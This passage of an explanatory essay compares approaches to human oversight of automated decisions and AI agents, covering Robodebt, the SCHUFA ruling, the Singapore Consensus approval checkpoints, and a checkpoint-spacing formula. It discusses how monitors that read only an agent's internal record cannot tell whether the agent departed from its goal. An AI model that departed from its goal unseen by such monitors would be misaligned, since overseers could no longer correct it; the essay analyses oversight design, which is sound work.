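- **Authority to override.** From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.
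- **Explanations.** In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly when they came with simple, easily understood explanations.
- **Intentions.** Staff at Australia's welfare agency were supposed to review the debt notices of an automated system known as Robodebt. Many passed them on without a proper check, because managers set targets for volume.

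The EDPS also cites an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received advice from a system designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice and tended to put the company's interests first, so giving them a veto would not have made the outcomes fairer.

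One of the twelve assumptions is that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants a "presumption of automation by default", under which the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone. This resembles the SCHUFA ruling, but the EDPS states that it is not interpreting the law. The presumption also applies before anything has gone wrong, whereas a court can act only after a refusal.

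The paper's cases were chosen to illustrate mistakes, so they can't show how often oversight fails. The paper also concentrates on real-time review before an output takes effect, which it describes as the most consequential moment for oversight. Its own cases make that hard to accept. The Polish advisers could intervene at that moment, but fixing the problem was up to the managers who had set the workload and the rules months earlier.

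### Decision points for agents

Rules about scores are written for one assessment followed by one choice. For agents, the *Singapore Consensus* of July 2026 acknowledges that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends that they instead make decisions at set points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Between those points, they can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or have another AI system help. Under a separate principle, people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent through mechanisms it cannot tamper with. The document records a consensus among researchers, companies and officials and has no legal force.

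The Singapore government's voluntary framework for agentic AI describes these set points more concretely. It calls on organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval and names four triggers for them. The examples below apply the triggers to two payments.

| Trigger | €4,200 to a known supplier, at the old price | €80,000 to a new account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes decision | No | Yes |
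| Irreversible action | Arguably, like any bank transfer | Yes |
| Outlier behaviour | No, because earlier bills were the same | Yes |
| Boundary set by the user | Only if the firm has a rule about amendments | Only if the firm has a rule about new accounts |

The triggers work well for the large payment. For the small one, they depend on the information the agent already has, since an agent that has not found the March amendment has no reason to treat the payment as unusual. Only the irreversibility trigger is likely to stop the small payment, but if it covers every transfer, the clerk will again face forty prompts on a Friday and the resulting approval fatigue. If the firm scheduled payments a day ahead, it could reserve the trigger for those that must go out immediately.

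The Singapore Consensus also recommends that firms relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible, but a firm's records include only the errors that somebody noticed. In the invented firm, where 40 of every 1,000 payments are bad, the approving clerk catches about 11, so the firm would record an error rate of about 1% when the true rate is 4%. A firm needs an independent check of a random sample of the agent's decisions before it relaxes any approval requirement.

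### Where outside evidence enters

Li and colleagues start from that evidence. They use the term "anchor" for the place where trusted outside information or human judgement enters a system. Their argument rests on a proof. Suppose two situations leave the same internal record, but the system has kept to its goal in one and departed from it in the other. A monitor that reads only the record must classify both the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them, and adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

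Their example is a reference in a scientific paper. An invented citation can look just like a real one, and only a search of the literature will tell them apart. Similarly, an invoice file with no amendment in it looks the same whether or not an amendment exists. This is a stricter form of the argument for giving reviewers independent access to earlier stages, and it applies equally to a clerk and to a second AI model that reviews the first.

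How much human involvement a task needs depends on how well someone can check the output, how long and irreversible the chain of actions is, how contested the goal is, and how much the decision calls for a person who can answer for it. Typical combinations of these factors form five tiers, and one task can belong to several.

| Tier | Example | Where people come in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Mechanically verifiable | Reconciling accounts | They review the specification and the checking software beforehand |
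| 2. Statistically auditable | Sorting content | They design and carry out audits of samples |
| 3. Long and open-ended | Agents on long tasks | At spaced checkpoints, before irreversible actions and in exceptional cases |
| 4. Goal-generating | Setting policy goals | They set and revise the goal, with AI analysis and advice |
| 5. Accountability-terminal | Medical sign-off | They give the final approval |

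Li and colleagues cite Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages as a way to decide where a human anchor stays, but they explicitly assign the stages only for the fourth tier, where AI does the analysis and a person makes the choice. The fifth tier clearly puts a person at the choice stage too. In the first two tiers, people mostly work before the agent starts or after it has finished.

For the third tier, there is a formula for the distance between checkpoints. If each step is correct with a probability of at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were correct, then *L* steps in a row are all correct with a probability of at least *p* to the power of *L*. To keep that above a target τ, the longest permissible stretch is

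L = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

With *p* = 0.95 and a target of 0.5, a person should check every 13 steps. With *p* = 0.99 and a stricter target of 0.9, they should check every 10 steps.

However, the checks have to be good. In the worked example, an agent takes 100 steps with eight checkpoints, and each checkpoint corrects an existing error with a probability of 0.99. The chance that at least one checkpoint leaves an error uncorrected is at most 3.8%. People in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 39% of silent defects. Replacing 0.99 with 0.39 raises the upper limit to 94%. Both figures are limits rather than forecasts, and Li and colleagues say that each firm must measure these probabilities itself. But the example shows that a schedule of checkpoints guarantees little without evidence of how well the people who staff them correct errors.

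### Comparing the rules

The missing March amendment is a useful test of all these approaches, although the two EU laws would not normally cover a payment to a supplier.

| Approach | What it turns on | Effect on the overpayment, if it applied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 22, read literally | Who decides last | None, because the clerk approves the payment |
| SCHUFA ruling | Who shaped the assessment | The agent's figure counts as the decision, and the supplier can contest it |
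| Article 14 | Whether a person can understand, override and stop the system | The clerk can refuse, but has no sign that anything is missing |
| Singapore's framework | Where someone can still prevent harm | The clerk sees the payment only if it meets a trigger |
| Li and colleagues | What outside evidence the judgement needs | Someone or something has to search the contract archive |
| Green's proposal | Whether tests show that the oversight works | The firm learns before launch how often the clerk misses such errors |

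A rule about who makes the final decision is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to find a signature, but people can just as easily comply with it without changing any outcome.

The SCHUFA test fits the experiments better, because people tend to follow an assessment they are given. But reliance is hard to prove, and a bank could try to disguise it by approving a few low scorers at random. The rights that follow from the ruling also belong to the person affected, who will use them only against errors that harm them, so a supplier overpaid by €420 is unlikely to complain.

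Rules that place the human where harm can still be prevented suit agents best, because they can apply to every cycle of an agent's loop. But to catch a harmful action that looks routine, these rules need the kind of outside reference that Li and colleagues describe.

A firm could combine these approaches by setting approval triggers, requiring a search of the archive and testing its clerk. But so far the binding rules among them protect people about whom a machine makes decisions, so a firm whose agent pays suppliers still has to decide for itself where in the process to put the clerk.
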